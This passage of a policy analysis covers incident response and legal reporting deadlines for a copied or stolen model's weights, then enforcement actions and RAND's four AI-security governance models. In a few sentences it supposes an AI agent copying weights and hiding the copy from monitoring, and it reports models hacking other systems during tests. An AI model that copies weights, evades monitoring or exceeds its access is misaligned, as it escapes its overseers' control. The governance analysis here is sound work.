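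Internal audit should lead the investigation. V6's custodian, the head of biosecurity testing, has to answer questions but shouldn't lead, because one of the custodian's testers may have made the copy. The head of security shouldn't lead either, because a security control may have failed. The company tells its board committee and outside auditor on the first day, although the accord sets no deadline for doing so.

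The investigators try to find out who made the copy, who has opened it, and whether it has left the site. Suppose one of the six authorized testers made it in January because the official system was slow. If the logs show nobody else opened it, the company has a discrepancy but probably not a theft. Suppose instead that at 3 p.m. on Wednesday the investigators find that a stranger downloaded the file with a stolen login. The table shows the reporting deadline in each case. The last column assumes that on March 20 the company learns that the thief has used the model to hurt someone.

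| Rule | Tester's copy only | Stranger downloaded it | The theft injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | No report | April 4 |
| New York | No report | No report | March 23 |
| EU code | Arguably March 6 | March 8 | March 30 for a death; April 4 for serious injury |
| FRONTIER Act, if it became law | Unclear | March 6, 3 p.m. | Theft already reported |

If there were an imminent risk of more deaths or serious injuries, both state acts would also require the company to alert the appropriate authorities by March 21.

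The first column is uncertain because the tester had permission to use V6 but not to copy it. The EU code counts a transfer from secure storage by an "unauthorised actor" as theft of weights, and a tester acting without approval might qualify as such an actor. The code's reporting period can also start when a company reasonably suspects a breach, so it would be safer to report by March 6 in the first two cases.

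If an AI agent made the copy and hid it from the company's monitoring, both states might require a report even though nobody was hurt, depending on whether the agent's behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A company that lacks the logs to tell whether anyone downloaded V6 may never have enough evidence to trigger a reporting deadline, so poor records could leave it with fewer duties than good ones would. If the company can't rule out theft, it should treat the copy as stolen.

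The tester's copy might still put the company in breach of California law. If the company promised in its framework to keep weights on approved systems, the attorney general could seek a penalty against it for breaking that promise. But the company has no duty to report this kind of failure, so the state might learn of it only from a whistleblower.

To close the entry for the tester's copy, the company destroys that copy and any investigation copies before two witnesses and records the destruction certificates. It searches the tester's other accounts, finds out how someone could rent storage without the security team knowing, and fixes the slow system that tempted the tester. The internal auditor then scans the site again and closes the entry. The company should keep the case file for at least five years, the minimum the EU code sets for incident records.

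If a thief has a copy, the company can't close the entry, because it can't destroy that copy. It should mark V6 as lost and assume from then on that someone is running it. The EU code also requires the company to update its risk assessment if the theft materially undermines its stated reasons for accepting the risk. The company must give the AI Office the revised report within five business days of approving it.

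### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

SB 53's reporting rule fits this case poorly because the break-in caused no known injuries. The rule might apply if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. The state could more easily use SB 53 against OpenAI if the company had failed to follow its own published framework.

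The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their models hacked other systems during tests. Anthropic has arranged for METR to review its incidents.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But the EU code commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The exemption seems easier to claim for a model that a company has never sold than for a test version of one already on sale. Its scope matters for inventories because checkpoints, helpful-only versions and model organisms mostly exist for research. If the exemption covers them all, the Commission may have little power over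 the copies that would be most dangerous to lose.

### RAND's four models

Governments could change these rules in several ways. Mitch and colleagues describe four models for governing AI security and rate their trade-offs.

| Model | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress requires high-risk developers to meet them | High | High | High |
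| Authorization for federal use | Developers must qualify before agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules and certifies members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices; government shares intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they seem reasonable. One penalty in the first model is stopping a company from operating, and a company is more likely to accept an expensive control if refusing could lead to that.

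The White House accord is closest to self-regulation, with outside auditors added. The California and New York laws are weaker than RAND's first model because they mostly let companies write their own standards. Under RAND's model, developers would first register their AI models and assess themselves. In-person government inspections and attempts to break into their systems would follow. Registration alone wouldn't list every copy of a model, but inspectors on site could ask to see such a list and test it.

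Mitch and colleagues would choose between the models based on how much harm AI could do and how far market pressure can prevent it. Market pressure is weak when an AI model is stolen and runs without safeguards, because many of the victims would never have been the developer's customers. This favors the first model, although it would need an act of Congress and would cost companies the most.

Authorization for federal use could start sooner, because the White House could set it up through its rules for government purchasing. Those rules could require a developer to show an auditor a complete register before an agency used its models. The register would have to cover the whole company, since one limited to the models that agencies buy would leave out V6. A developer could avoid the requirement by turning down government work, and might do so if the rules were strict enough to be useful.
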